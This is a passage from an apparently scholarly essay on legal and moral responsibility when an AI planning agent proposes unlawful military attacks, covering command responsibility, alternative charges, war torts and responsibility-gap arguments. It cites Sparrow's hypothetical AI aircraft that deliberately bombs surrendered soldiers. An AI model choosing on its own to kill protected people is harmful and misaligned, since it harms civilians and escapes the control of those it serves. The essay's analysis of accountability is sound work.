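Distance is a much weaker excuse for someone in charge of software. Even from another continent, a commander can usually suspend an agent without witnesses, transport or a foreign government's permission. The vendor may control access to the model, much as local authorities controlled access to Bemba's witnesses. That could make the agent harder to investigate, but the commander could still switch it off.

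The law would not always require the commander to suspend the agent completely, however. If tests show that the agent mislabels only water and power stations, the commander could bar it from proposing attacks near utilities, or have an officer inspect every such target. Either measure would be less disruptive and might solve the problem. But if nobody knows what causes the errors, there is little reason to think a narrow restriction would prevent them. The obvious measure is then to suspend the agent, at least from planning attacks.

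A commander might answer that the human staff would make even more mistakes. That comparison should cover the number of plans as well as the error rate. Suppose the agent writes 40 plans a day and one in 200 contains an unlawful attack, while a tired staff writes ten a day and one in 100 does. Over 30 days, the agent would produce six unlawful plans on average and the staff three. Suspending the agent could therefore halve the number of unlawful attacks, even though each human plan was twice as likely to contain one. The commander could still argue that a slower headquarters would lose the battle, and under the Bemba appeal a court would have to consider that risk.

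Correcting the agent after an attack does not excuse a commander who ignored an earlier warning. Case Matrix Network quotes a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling, which held that the duties to prevent and to punish are not "two alternative and equally satisfying options". A commander who received the test report in May, did nothing, and had the fault repaired only after an attack in June could still be liable for failing to prevent the attack.

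### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

The Yugoslavia tribunal did not require proof that a superior's failure to prevent a crime had caused it. The words "as a result of" in Article 28 seem to require some connection, but the judges in Bemba disagreed about what they mean. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the trial judges thought it would be enough to show that the crimes would not have happened without the failure, but did not require this. Judge Sylvia Steiner and the two appeal dissenters accepted a "high probability" that proper action would have prevented the crimes. Two judges in the appeal majority rejected any need for a causal link.

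Bemba's acquittal did not settle the disagreement, because it rested on other grounds. Buchan and Tsagourias would base the causal link on the commander's control, so that it exists whenever a commander could have corrected a known fault and didn't. This would make causation easy to prove, but the words "as a result of" would then add little to the test.

The disagreement matters when the missing measure is imperfect. If the commander should have suspended the agent, causation is fairly easy to establish, because a suspended agent would not have written the unlawful plan. Suppose instead that the commander should have introduced a review that catches nine unlawful plans in ten. The review would have had about a 90% chance of stopping any particular attack. That could satisfy the "high probability" test, but the 10% chance that the attack would have happened anyway might be enough for reasonable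 doubt under a strict but-for test. If the review would have caught only half the unlawful plans, even the "high probability" test would be difficult to meet.

A failure to punish or report cannot cause a crime that is already over, but it could contribute to a later one if a known fault stays uncorrected.

### One unlawful plan in 200

A commander may learn from testing that unlawful attacks will happen without learning when or where. The agent described earlier produces one unlawful plan in 200. If the headquarters approves 40 of its plans a day, it approves 1,200 over 30 days. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those plans contains an unlawful attack is 1 − 0.995^1200, or about 99.8%. A review that catches nine in ten unlawful plans reduces the rate to one in 2,000 and the 30-day chance to about 45%.

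| Unlawful plans caught in review | Chance in a single plan | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Average number in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 18% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.05% | 2% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 6% | 0.06 |

These rates are invented, and Drinkall's simulations do not supply a figure for a real headquarters. The errors may also not be independent. A single fault in reading aerial images could produce several unlawful plans in one town and none elsewhere for weeks. The average number of unlawful plans would stay the same, but a month without any would be more likely.

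A prosecutor could argue that a 99.8% chance is knowledge in any ordinary sense. The tribunals did not require a commander to know the time, place or victims of a crime, and in Strugar's case they accepted notice of a risk well below certainty. The commander here also has better information than one who hears that a few soldiers have been drinking. If knowledge had to concern one identifiable plan, a headquarters could approve thousands of plans, expect several unlawful attacks and still deny knowing about any.

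The defence would argue that "about to" suggests a crime that is taking shape, whereas each plan the commander approves has a 99.5% chance of containing no unlawful attack. In the appeal of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, the judges distinguished information about the general situation from information that subordinates might commit crimes. Any general who sends a large army into a long war can also be nearly certain that some soldier will commit a crime. If that counted as knowledge, command responsibility would come close to strict liability (liability without proof of fault), which the tribunals and the International Criminal Court have rejected.

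The defence's best argument is the comparison with a large army, but a general knows something about soldiers as a whole, while the commander has a measured error rate for one system that the headquarters can restrict or switch off. That error rate should therefore count as notice that requires the commander to inquire and act. It is much weaker proof that the commander actually knew a crime was about to happen, because it does not show which of the 200 plans was unlawful.

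Even as evidence that the commander was on notice, the error rate helps only if the expected attacks would be crimes, and six honest mistakes over a month would not be. The figure would be more useful to a prosecutor if the commander also knew that an operator was passing on plans after recognising civilian targets in them. An operator who knew only the error rate would be taking a risk with each plan. That might amount to recklessness, but it falls far short of the virtual certainty that the Rome Statute generally requires.

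The commander's response would then decide the case. Reducing the 30-day chance from 99.8% to 45% is a large improvement, but a court could ask why the headquarters stopped there. A second review that caught nine in ten of the remaining unlawful plans would reduce it to about 6% if the two reviews were independent. At ten minutes per plan, one officer could review all 40 of a day's plans in less than seven hours. The commander would struggle to call that unreasonable unless no suitably trained officer was available.

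## Choosing another charge or remedy when command responsibility fails

When no subordinate has committed a crime, a prosecutor can still charge the people who handled the plan for their own conduct. Nobody yet knows how courts would treat such charges. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

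### Commission and ordering

A prosecutor would probably first charge the commander with directing an attack at a civilian object. The defence might reply that the software chose the target. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, even if an algorithm identifies, selects and engages the target. Her argument is easier to accept for a planning agent, because a person approves its plan and a crew carries it out.

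The wording of the offence also helps the prosecutor. Several of the Rome Statute's offences use the term "directing" an attack. Gaeta suggests that this covers every step of deciding on the attack, whereas "launching" or "making" an attack covers only the violence itself. A commander who approves Plan A in a headquarters far from the fighting has directed the attack in that sense. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, treats unlawful attacks as grave breaches only if they cause death or serious injury.

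That difference matters if an agent revises the plan and sends it to the guns while the commander watches and does nothing. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) notes that a person seems able to commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a result. The commander might therefore have committed the Protocol's crime but not the Statute's. Neither treaty makes it a crime in itself to skip a precaution, such as checking what a building is.

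Ordering is the obvious alternative charge when someone else fires. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, as Saxon describes it, a person in authority must give an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out, and the order must contribute substantially to that crime. An order can take any form, so a click on "approve" that releases tasks to the guns would count as one. But the person who receives the order must then commit the crime, and the artillery crew at the bridge thought they were shelling a supply node. Ordering is a better charge when the crew also knew what they were shelling.

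A written statement of intent could help prove what a commander ordered. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* discusses "advance control directives", in which a commander records legal and operational intent before a system starts work. Such a record could also help the defence if the agent's plan departed from it and the commander had no way of noticing.

### Whether recklessness is enough

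A commander who suspected that the supply node was something else but approved the attack anyway consciously took an unjustified risk. This is recklessness, and whether it is a war crime depends largely on the court.

The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient in the Galić case, which concerned the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Gaeta reads the 2003 judgment as requiring intent to carry out the attack, but only recklessness about whether its targets were civilians. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I also accepts recklessness. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) points out that the commentary excludes ordinary negligence, although someone who fails to seek precise information deserves at least a disciplinary penalty.

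Article 30 of the Rome Statute is stricter, because it requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A commander who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a site is civilian does not know that it is civilian. The court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges interpret the offences, also requires intent as to the target's civilian status.

In *The Combatant's Stance*, Ohlin (2016) thought it unsettled whether Article 30 allows convictions for recklessness or for *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Some scholars argue for a broader reading by counting *dolus eventualis* as a form of intent, while others rely on the words "unless otherwise provided". But Saxon cites the court's 2012 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga as excluding both. Zamani reports that the later Katanga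 case confirmed this strict reading, so a prosecutor at the court would be unwise to build a case on recklessness.

The prosecutor could instead charge the commander with launching a disproportionate attack, a crime that does not require intent to hit civilians. If the commander believed the site was a supply node but the screen showed 30 expected civilian deaths, the charge would be that the commander knew this harm was clearly excessive for the advantage expected. The case would be stronger if the screen also showed Plan B, with two expected deaths. However, Gaeta points out that the Statute's list of crimes for civil wars omits both disproportionate attacks and attacks on civilian objects. In a civil war, the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander was attacking the civilians themselves.

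Accepting recklessness would not solve every case either. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo examined the mental element for indiscriminate attacks, including those in which AI supports targeting decisions. The Asser Institute's summary, *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, reports her finding that even *dolus eventualis* could be too demanding in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide. An officer who trusts the screen completely has not consciously taken a risk, so automation bias can be a defence to a charge of recklessness even though it makes a bad approval more likely.

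Doubts may also be spread among several people. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of strikes in which the targeting specialist blames pressure from the commander, while the commander blames the information in the target file. Prosecutors have to prove what each defendant knew, so they cannot combine an analyst's suspicion with a commander's decision to make one guilty mind.

### Planning and indirect perpetration

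A prosecutor might consider a charge of "planning" when an attack began with a bad plan. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, according to Saxon, this charge required one or more people to design criminal conduct that someone later carried out. The planners had to intend the crime or be aware of a substantial likelihood that it would follow, and their planning had to contribute substantially to it.

An AI-designed plan makes the first requirement hard to prove, because the defendant may not have thought of the attack before the agent proposed it. A prosecutor could answer that the staff designed the plan together by setting the objective, choosing the data and selecting one of several options. This argument is persuasive if they changed the agent's settings until it proposed the attack they wanted, but weaker if they accepted the first plan offered.

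The Rome Statute does not list planning as a form of liability for war crimes. Fabricio Guariglia, then a senior appeals lawyer in the prosecutor's office, told Saxon that the drafters wanted forms of liability that most major legal traditions recognised, and that planning was uncommon in continental systems. Most planning would still count as assisting a crime or contributing to a group's crime, so the omission should rarely decide a case.

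Indirect perpetration means committing a crime through someone else. The German scholar Claus Roxin extended the idea after the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised mass murder through a bureaucracy. In Roxin's theory, the person behind the crime controls an organisation that routinely carries out orders, and can replace any member who refuses. Ohlin argues that the theory fits an autonomous weapon surprisingly well, because the weapon also carries out orders routinely and has replaceable parts, and its freedom to choose targets resembles the discretion of bureaucrats.

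The text of the Rome Statute is a serious obstacle to this argument. Article 25 covers a crime committed through "another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", so the agent must be a person, even if not a guilty one. If Gaeta is right that the user performs the attack, prosecutors don't need to extend that wording to AI agents.

Indirect perpetration is more useful when one person acts through another. An officer who knows that the supply node is a water station can commit the crime through an artillery crew that doesn't know. Ohlin notes that even the older, narrower doctrine covered a defendant who manipulated a sane person into acting under a mistake of fact. The prosecutor must still prove that the officer knew the target was a water station.

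### Aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting could apply to people further from the attack, including vendors. The Yugoslavia tribunal required the accused to have given assistance, encouragement or moral support that had a substantial effect on the crime, and to have known that it helped. In Perišić's case in 2013, its appeal judges held that the help must also be "specifically directed" at the crime, but a different panel rejected this condition in 2014. Saxon concludes that it no longer applies. This matters to a company that sells an army a general-purpose planner, because very little of the company's work is directed at any particular attack.

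The Rome Statute requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Suppose a developer learns that officers are using the agent to disguise attacks on civilians, and keeps maintaining it only because the contract pays well. The developer might be guilty under the tribunal's test but not under the Statute's. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could use another part of Article 25, which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Under that part, it is enough that the contributor knows the group intends the crime.

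If every human made an honest mistake, a charge of aiding fails, as command responsibility does, because no one committed an underlying crime. Ohlin explains that an accomplice's liability depends on a crime by someone else, the principal.

### Proposals for new criminal liability

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", a companion to their concept of digital subordinates. The AI system would serve as the missing principal, though nobody would prosecute it. People who knowingly relied on it in ways that made unlawful attacks more likely could then be accessories to what it did.

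Scharf and Bazzy rely on the 2014 Katanga judgment. Prosecutors had charged Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him as an accessory because he had knowingly made a significant contribution, including weapons, to the group that carried out the attack. They compare his role to that of a targeting system, which makes the killing possible without killing anyone itself.

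Scharf and Bazzy's comparison with Katanga doesn't support their conclusion. The fighters at Bogoro intended their crimes, and Katanga was an accessory to them. If the software has Katanga's role, the case still needs someone who committed the crimes with intent, as the fighters did. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend liability to people who "should have known" that their contribution helped a system bypass legal safeguards, which is a much lower standard than Article 30. Their aim of removing the advantage of staying ignorant about a system is sensible, but it would require new legislation rather than a new reading of the Katanga judgment.

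Strict liability would remove the need to prove knowledge. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake that would make participation in an AI-assisted military system sufficient for liability. The proposal borrows from the broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, under which the Yugoslavia tribunal could convict members of a criminal group for foreseeable crimes outside their plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that foreseeability is itself a mental requirement, that the Rome Statute doesn't include this form of liability and that the Cambodia tribunal refused to apply it. A true strict-liability rule would need treaty changes, and some experts fear that negotiations could weaken existing protections. Such a rule would also raise the question of whether blame without fault is fair.

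Developer liability has more support, at least for developers who could see the danger. Gaeta reports Bo's view that programmers keep significant control over a weapon after delivery and could be responsible if they could understand and foresee the risk of a crime. Gaeta is more doubtful because programmers usually work in peacetime and without a particular conflict in mind. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Gaeta suggests, without exploring the idea, that if this duty also applied to individuals, reviewers or developers who seriously neglected it could be criminally liable. To use this argument in the bridge case, a prosecutor would first have to show that planning software is a means or method of warfare.

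Causation would also be difficult to prove, because a mission, a wrong label, an approval and a crew come between the developer's code and the shells. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen, but warns that this may be impossible to establish if the model is opaque.

A separate offence of dereliction would punish a commander for neglecting a duty rather than for someone else's crime. Some judges have read command responsibility that way, but Spadaro notes that most scholars and judges do not. Germany has had an offence of failing to supervise subordinates since 2002, with maximum sentences of five years for intentional neglect and three for negligence. That offence still requires a subordinate to commit a crime, so a version for planning agents would have to drop that condition.

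Ohlin proposes something similar, an offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Domestic law separates murder from manslaughter, and he thinks it is unfair to give a reckless commander the same label as one who deliberately attacks civilians. He doubts that the Rome Statute's member states would agree to such a change.

A dereliction offence seems the most promising of these reforms. Prosecutors could prove neglect from test reports, certificates and approval records, without having to claim that software had committed a crime. Legislators should limit the offence to serious neglect that contributes to serious harm, or every missed check could lead to a trial. The offence would still not cover an attack that happened despite reasonable precautions.

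### Military discipline

Some countries already punish dereliction in their own forces. Under U.S. military law, a court martial can convict a service member of neglecting their duties without finding that a war crime occurred. An officer who skips a required target check has broken the procedure whether a person or an AI agent designed the plan.

James Kraska's idea of "command accountability", which Spadaro summarises, combines criminal responsibility with administrative and non-judicial measures, in keeping with how armed forces work. A superior who loses confidence in a commander can remove them on much less evidence than a conviction requires. This makes discipline quick, and it can be applied to the officer who wrote a bad approval procedure as well as the one who followed it.

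In October 2015, a U.S. aircrew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a nearby building that the Taliban had taken. The attack killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The victims' families received condolence payments and an official account of the errors, but no public trial, and Médecins Sans Frontières continued to call for an independent investigation.

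### State responsibility and war torts

Victims of an AI-designed attack may care more about compensation than about who goes to prison. International criminal law is a poor way to get it, since the International Criminal Court can order a person to pay reparations only after convicting them. After its judges acquitted Bemba, they could not order reparations for the victims in his case.

A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is convicted. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes state responsibility as a form of collective responsibility that complements prosecuting individuals. A claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Gaeta considers attribution beyond question when a state's armed forces use an autonomous weapon, even if the weapon does something its user did not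 intend. Attribution is easier still to show at the bridge, because soldiers approved the plan and fired the guns. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

Proving a breach is harder. The state could argue that its forces took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake violates the rule of distinction. Missing checks would weaken that defence. The claimant could also rely on failures by several people without proving that any one of them knew all the facts.

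Families usually can't bring the claim themselves. Their government has to take it up, and an international court needs both states' consent to hear it. Foreign courts are rarely an alternative. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil claims over Nazi war crimes. Governments sometimes settle instead. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay China $28 million for the building. China had the diplomatic weight to press for these payments, which the relatives of people killed at a small-town water station may not have.

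Crootof proposes "war torts" for cases in which an autonomous weapon seriously violates the law but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She argues that no one can or should be criminally liable in such cases. The state would instead bear a responsibility similar to civil liability for accidents. Compensation would no longer depend on finding a guilty soldier, and states would have a financial reason to buy safer systems and test them properly.

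The proposal concerns autonomous weapons, so it would need rewording to cover planning agents. A rule that compensated claimants only when AI had caused an attack could leave them arguing at length over whether the agent or the approving officer was the real cause. It would be simpler to compensate for any unlawful attack, however the forces planned it, since the family's loss is the same.

War torts would also be an incomplete remedy. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and a state's payment should not spare an officer who deliberately attacked civilians from punishment. Saxon considers fines and other economic penalties insufficient by themselves for especially serious wrongs, and would use state responsibility alongside prosecutions.

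### Charging the bridge attack

Suppose the brigade commander at the bridge writes the intent and lets an operations officer approve the plan. A developer at the vendor's office built the agent's labelling and scoring. The officer approves Plan A during a war between two states, and the shelling kills civilians.

The table compares three versions of the facts. In the second, all three have read a test report showing that the agent often labels water stations as supply nodes. The commander still lets the agent plan attacks near the town, the officer approves the plan without opening a recent image, and the developer postpones a repair. In the third, the commander knows what the site is and uses the false label to hide a deliberate attack.

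| Facts | Commander | Approving officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No war crime; discipline if the approval procedure was careless | No war crime; discipline for any missed check | No war crime |
| Warning ignored | Possible ordering charge under the tribunal's test; difficult under the Rome Statute; strong dereliction case | Possible reckless attack under the tribunal's test; difficult under the Rome Statute; strong dereliction case | Weak case for aiding; possible civil or regulatory claim |
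| Deliberate cover | Directing the attack, or committing it through others | Guilty if he or she knew and helped; otherwise an unwitting instrument | Guilty of assisting if he or she knew and had the required purpose; otherwise probably no war crime |

If everyone made an honest mistake, the victims would have to seek compensation from the state. Whether they received it would depend on the government's willingness to pay, or on whether another state could bring a claim. A war-tort rule that covered planning agents would help victims most in this case, because they would not have to identify anyone at fault.

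Under the second version, the officer is easier to charge than the commander. The officer had a particular site on the screen and a warning about that kind of site, while the commander had only allowed the agent to keep working. But if a court that accepts recklessness convicts the officer, prosecutors can again use command responsibility against the commander. Under the Rome Statute, the best chance of convicting the officer would be a disproportionate-attack charge, provided the screen displayed the 30 expected deaths. The test report alone would not prove that anyone knew this site was civilian.

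The developer's delay would help explain the attack, but the developer did not know that anyone was going to commit a crime. A national product-safety law or the vendor's contract with the army might provide a penalty, but neither would necessarily give the families anything.

In the third version, the agent makes the commander's intent harder to prove but does not change the crime. The log might show that the penalty for each expected civilian death was 1 that morning, which kept Plan B ahead, and that the commander then cut it to 0.4, which put Plan A ahead by 70 to 67.2. That edit would be good evidence of indifference to civilian deaths. To prove a deliberate attack on a civilian object, the prosecutor would also need evidence that the commander knew what the site was, such as a record that the commander had opened a recent image of the water station and left the label unchanged.

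The commander could face trial even if the artillery crew recognised the water station and refused to fire. Under the Rome Statute, a person who takes a substantial step towards a crime can be punished for attempting it if only circumstances outside their control prevent it. Sending the fire order would probably count as a substantial step.

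## Judging whether it is fair to blame the commander

Even if a prosecutor finds a charge that fits the commander at the bridge, the commander may not deserve the blame. Philosophers have debated this moral question since the early 2000s, mostly about autonomous weapons. Some believe these weapons create a responsibility gap, in which people suffer serious harm but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

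### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that people who operate an ordinary machine as its manual describes accept responsibility for the results, because they know from the manual what the machine will do and can therefore control it. If a candle burns down a house during proper use, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after delivery, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens to it in use. The manufacturer can't fully describe that behaviour in advance, and the operator can't fully predict it. Matthias didn't think society would give up such machines, and concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

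Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap as an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Combined with Matthias's account of control, his argument runs as follows:

1. Armies may use a means of fighting only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. They owe this to the people they kill and to the relatives.
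2. People can fairly answer only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts.
3. Neither the designers nor the commander control what a highly autonomous weapon decides to attack.
4. The weapon can't answer for the deaths, because nobody can punish it.
5. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to fully control but understand too little to be responsible for what they do.

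The third premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His argument applies only to weapons that make their own choices in some stronger sense, which he admits remains somewhat mysterious.

### When a person approved the plan

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until faster combat pushed people out of the decision. But he noticed that approval leaves part of the problem in place. A fighter pilot may rely on a display in which AI has turned radar signals into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for shooting. The commander who read "supply node" in a summary was in much the same position.

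Approval gives the commander control over the attack. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) proposes a demanding test, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. The commander at the bridge passes, since the guns would shell the site if the commander approved Plan A and would not if the commander rejected it. But the commander didn't know that the site was a water station. When a planner's output needs approval, the argument for a responsibility gap must therefore rest on the commander's ignorance.

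Ignorance is a weaker basis for a responsibility gap, because people can often find out what they don't know. Matthias thinks humans can't supervise a machine that has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. He adds that if an expert were available to check every result, nobody would need the machine. This is true of his example, a cancer-diagnosis program in a rural area without a pathologist, but not of most planning. An officer can check a target in minutes, while a staff may need hours to write a plan, so a headquarters can sensibly use both an agent and a reviewer. The commander at the bridge could have asked for a recent image, so the ignorance was avoidable and there is no gap.

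Now suppose the intelligence officer had studied a recent image, seen military trucks beside the building and reasonably confirmed it as a supply node. Nobody would deserve blame, but there still might not be a responsibility gap. Himmelreich says a gap arises only if a human who had done the same thing as the machine would have been responsible. A careful human planner could have made the same mistake innocently, so the attack would be a tragic accident. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

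A planning agent would create a responsibility gap if it made a mistake that would be inexcusable in a person and that nobody had a fair chance to prevent. For example, it might order an attack on a building that its own data listed as a hospital. A reviewer could catch that mistake by reading the target list, so the risk of a gap is greatest when the agent revises plans and issues orders by itself.

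### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

Sparrow considered the programmer, the commander and the machine separately, and rejected each as the party to hold responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military hierarchy distributes responsibility among a weapon's creators and the civilian and military superiors who decide how to use it. At the bridge, one officer may have let the target database go out of date, another may have removed the sources from the summary, and a general may have set a deadline that left no time for checks. Each of them could deserve part of the blame.

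Sharing blame across the hierarchy reflects how organisations fail and avoids the search for a single culprit. But if everyone acted reasonably, there is no blame to share. The people with the most influence may also avoid their share.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with little control can take the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

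One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose, which stalled the aircraft, and the crew failed to recover. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Also, neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

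Elish found a similar pattern in the case of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

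An officer who approves 40 plans a day could easily be blamed in this way, because the officer's name is on every approval and the vendor and the ministry may both prefer an investigation that goes no further. Operators can still be at fault under Elish's argument. The Air France pilots made serious mistakes, and the safety driver was looking down before the crash. The question is whether other people contributed as much and escaped blame.

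Whether it is fair to blame a commander depends partly on rank. A brigade commander can ask for more reviewers, restrict the agent or refuse to use it for attacks near a town. A captain whose orders allow two minutes per plan may have none of these options, and is in a position much closer to the safety driver's. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that audit trails provide the evidence needed to hold commanders to account. The same evidence could protect the captain by showing how little time he or she had to approve each plan and who set the limit.

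Careful investigation can also prevent a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Months of inquiries had traced the accidents to the software before the press reported them, so the manufacturer took the blame instead of the technicians. A minister who names the responsible officer within a day of an unlawful strike is probably guessing, because an investigation like that takes much longer.

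### Delegating at a known risk

Perhaps the commander is at fault for using the agent at all. Himmelreich argues that commanders control the risk they create, even if they don't control which target a machine attacks. He imagines a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but is plainly responsible for the death.

The killer wants someone to die, whereas a commander usually hopes that nobody will attack civilians by mistake. Himmelreich therefore adds a second case, in which the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue that kills both the climber and a ranger. The leader must explain the decision and may owe the families an apology, but doesn't deserve blame if the risk was reasonable. Filler is stricter, and holds that commanders are morally culpable if they authorise a system that nobody can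 reliably understand in the situation where they use it.

Matthias anticipated an appeal to statistics. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still happen, and the question of who is responsible remains open. He is right that an average doesn't show who is at fault for a single failure, but a commander can use it to predict the results of a long series of decisions. The commander whose agent was expected to produce six unlawful plans a month couldn't have known which plans would be unlawful, but had reason to expect about six.

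Himmelreich limits his argument to cases in which using the machine risks harm and not using it doesn't. Commanders rarely have a risk-free alternative. Switching off that agent would halve the expected number of unlawful plans, but the human staff would still produce one unlawful plan in 100 on average. Over that month's 300 plans, their chance of producing at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the agent were the safer planner, the commander would instead have to defend choosing the human staff. The commander has to justify the choice between the two risks, and deserves blame only if the justification is poor.

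Crootof objects that it is unjust to punish commanders for conduct they can neither predict nor punish. Her point about prediction is persuasive when a fault first appears after thorough testing, but much less so when the commander has read the error rate and done nothing. Her point about punishment is morally weaker, whatever its effect on the legal duty to punish. An owner who lets a dog run loose after it has bitten two children deserves blame if it bites a third, even though the dog can't stand trial. Similarly, a commander can't control an AI agent by punishing it, but can still test it, restrict it and switch it off.

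### Accepting liability in advance

Commanders could also agree to take the blame when they accept the job. The U.S. Navy already does something like this, according to *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019). New commanding officers receive a document, the Charge of Command, which describes their responsibility as "absolute".

Pyle, a Navy lawyer, tests this tradition on the case of the USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer that collided with a cargo ship near Japan in June 2017, killing seven sailors. The captain had gone to bed, and the officer in charge of the bridge failed to change course or call him. The Navy removed the captain from command and charged him, then dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance. Pyle thinks the captain should have been held equally responsible if an automated system had made the same mistake, partly because software is often more predictable than a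 tired junior officer.

Sparrow worried that blaming commanders would be unfair to them. Schieman answers in *The Soldier's Share*, "so much the worse for fairness." He argues that commanders have always carried a heavy burden because they are uniquely able to set the conditions under which others use force, and that sophisticated weapons will require even more foresight from them.

Accepting responsibility makes some consequences fair. An officer who has agreed to answer for a ship or a headquarters has little reason to complain about losing command after a disaster, even without being at fault. But agreement can't make someone guilty of other people's crimes. Even the commission that sentenced Yamashita to death called it "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer merely because one of his soldiers had committed murder.

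The agreement must also be informed and reasonably free. The operators Matthias describes accepted responsibility because they had a manual that described what the machine would do. A commander who inherits an untested agent has nothing comparable, and might end their career by refusing the post. Pyle accepts that commanders may bear less responsibility if their superiors ordered them to use a machine against their advice. Commanders should therefore see the test results before they accept, and have a real opportunity to object.

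Darryl Robinson, a Canadian scholar of international criminal law, makes the more basic objection that command responsibility already convicts superiors of crimes they did not commit. Under the tribunals' case law, judges could convict a general in connection with a massacre because he failed to punish it afterwards, even if he had contributed nothing to the killings. Robinson believes this conflicts with the principle that people should be guilty only of wrongs they culpably took part in.

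Extending the doctrine to AI agents would make this problem worse, because the commander could be labelled guilty of a crime that nobody had committed. Robinson has defended holding commanders liable for criminal negligence, because command over armed forces is so dangerous. His complaint about the doctrine is a good reason to convict a negligent commander of neglect instead of murder.

### What the subordinate's moral agency contributes

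Having a human subordinate plan an attack matters morally for at least three reasons. The subordinate can refuse, as soldiers sometimes must. If the plan is criminal, the victims can blame the subordinate. And the superior seems only partly at fault, because another person made the plan. An AI agent without moral agency can't bear blame, so it is unclear what happens to the commander's share.

A commander can share the blame for an AI agent's bad plan even if the agent can't do wrong, because negligence doesn't require a second wrongdoer. A driver who ignores worn brakes is to blame for the crash even if nobody else did anything wrong. The best argument against blaming the commander is that superiors are to blame for allowing somebody else to do wrong, so if the agent can't do wrong, its bad plan is a misfortune, like a shell with a defective fuse. This argument is convincing when the commander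 tested the agent, restricted it sensibly and had its targets checked, but it fails as a general rule.

Others would say the share stays the same. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl near Mahmudiyah in Iraq and killed her parents and younger sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a mental health form, he had listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. Schieman argues that his leaders were to blame for leaving him on duty, and might have been negligent even if he had never killed the family. Their fault didn't depend on his, because they would have ignored the same warnings even if a court had found him too ill to be responsible.

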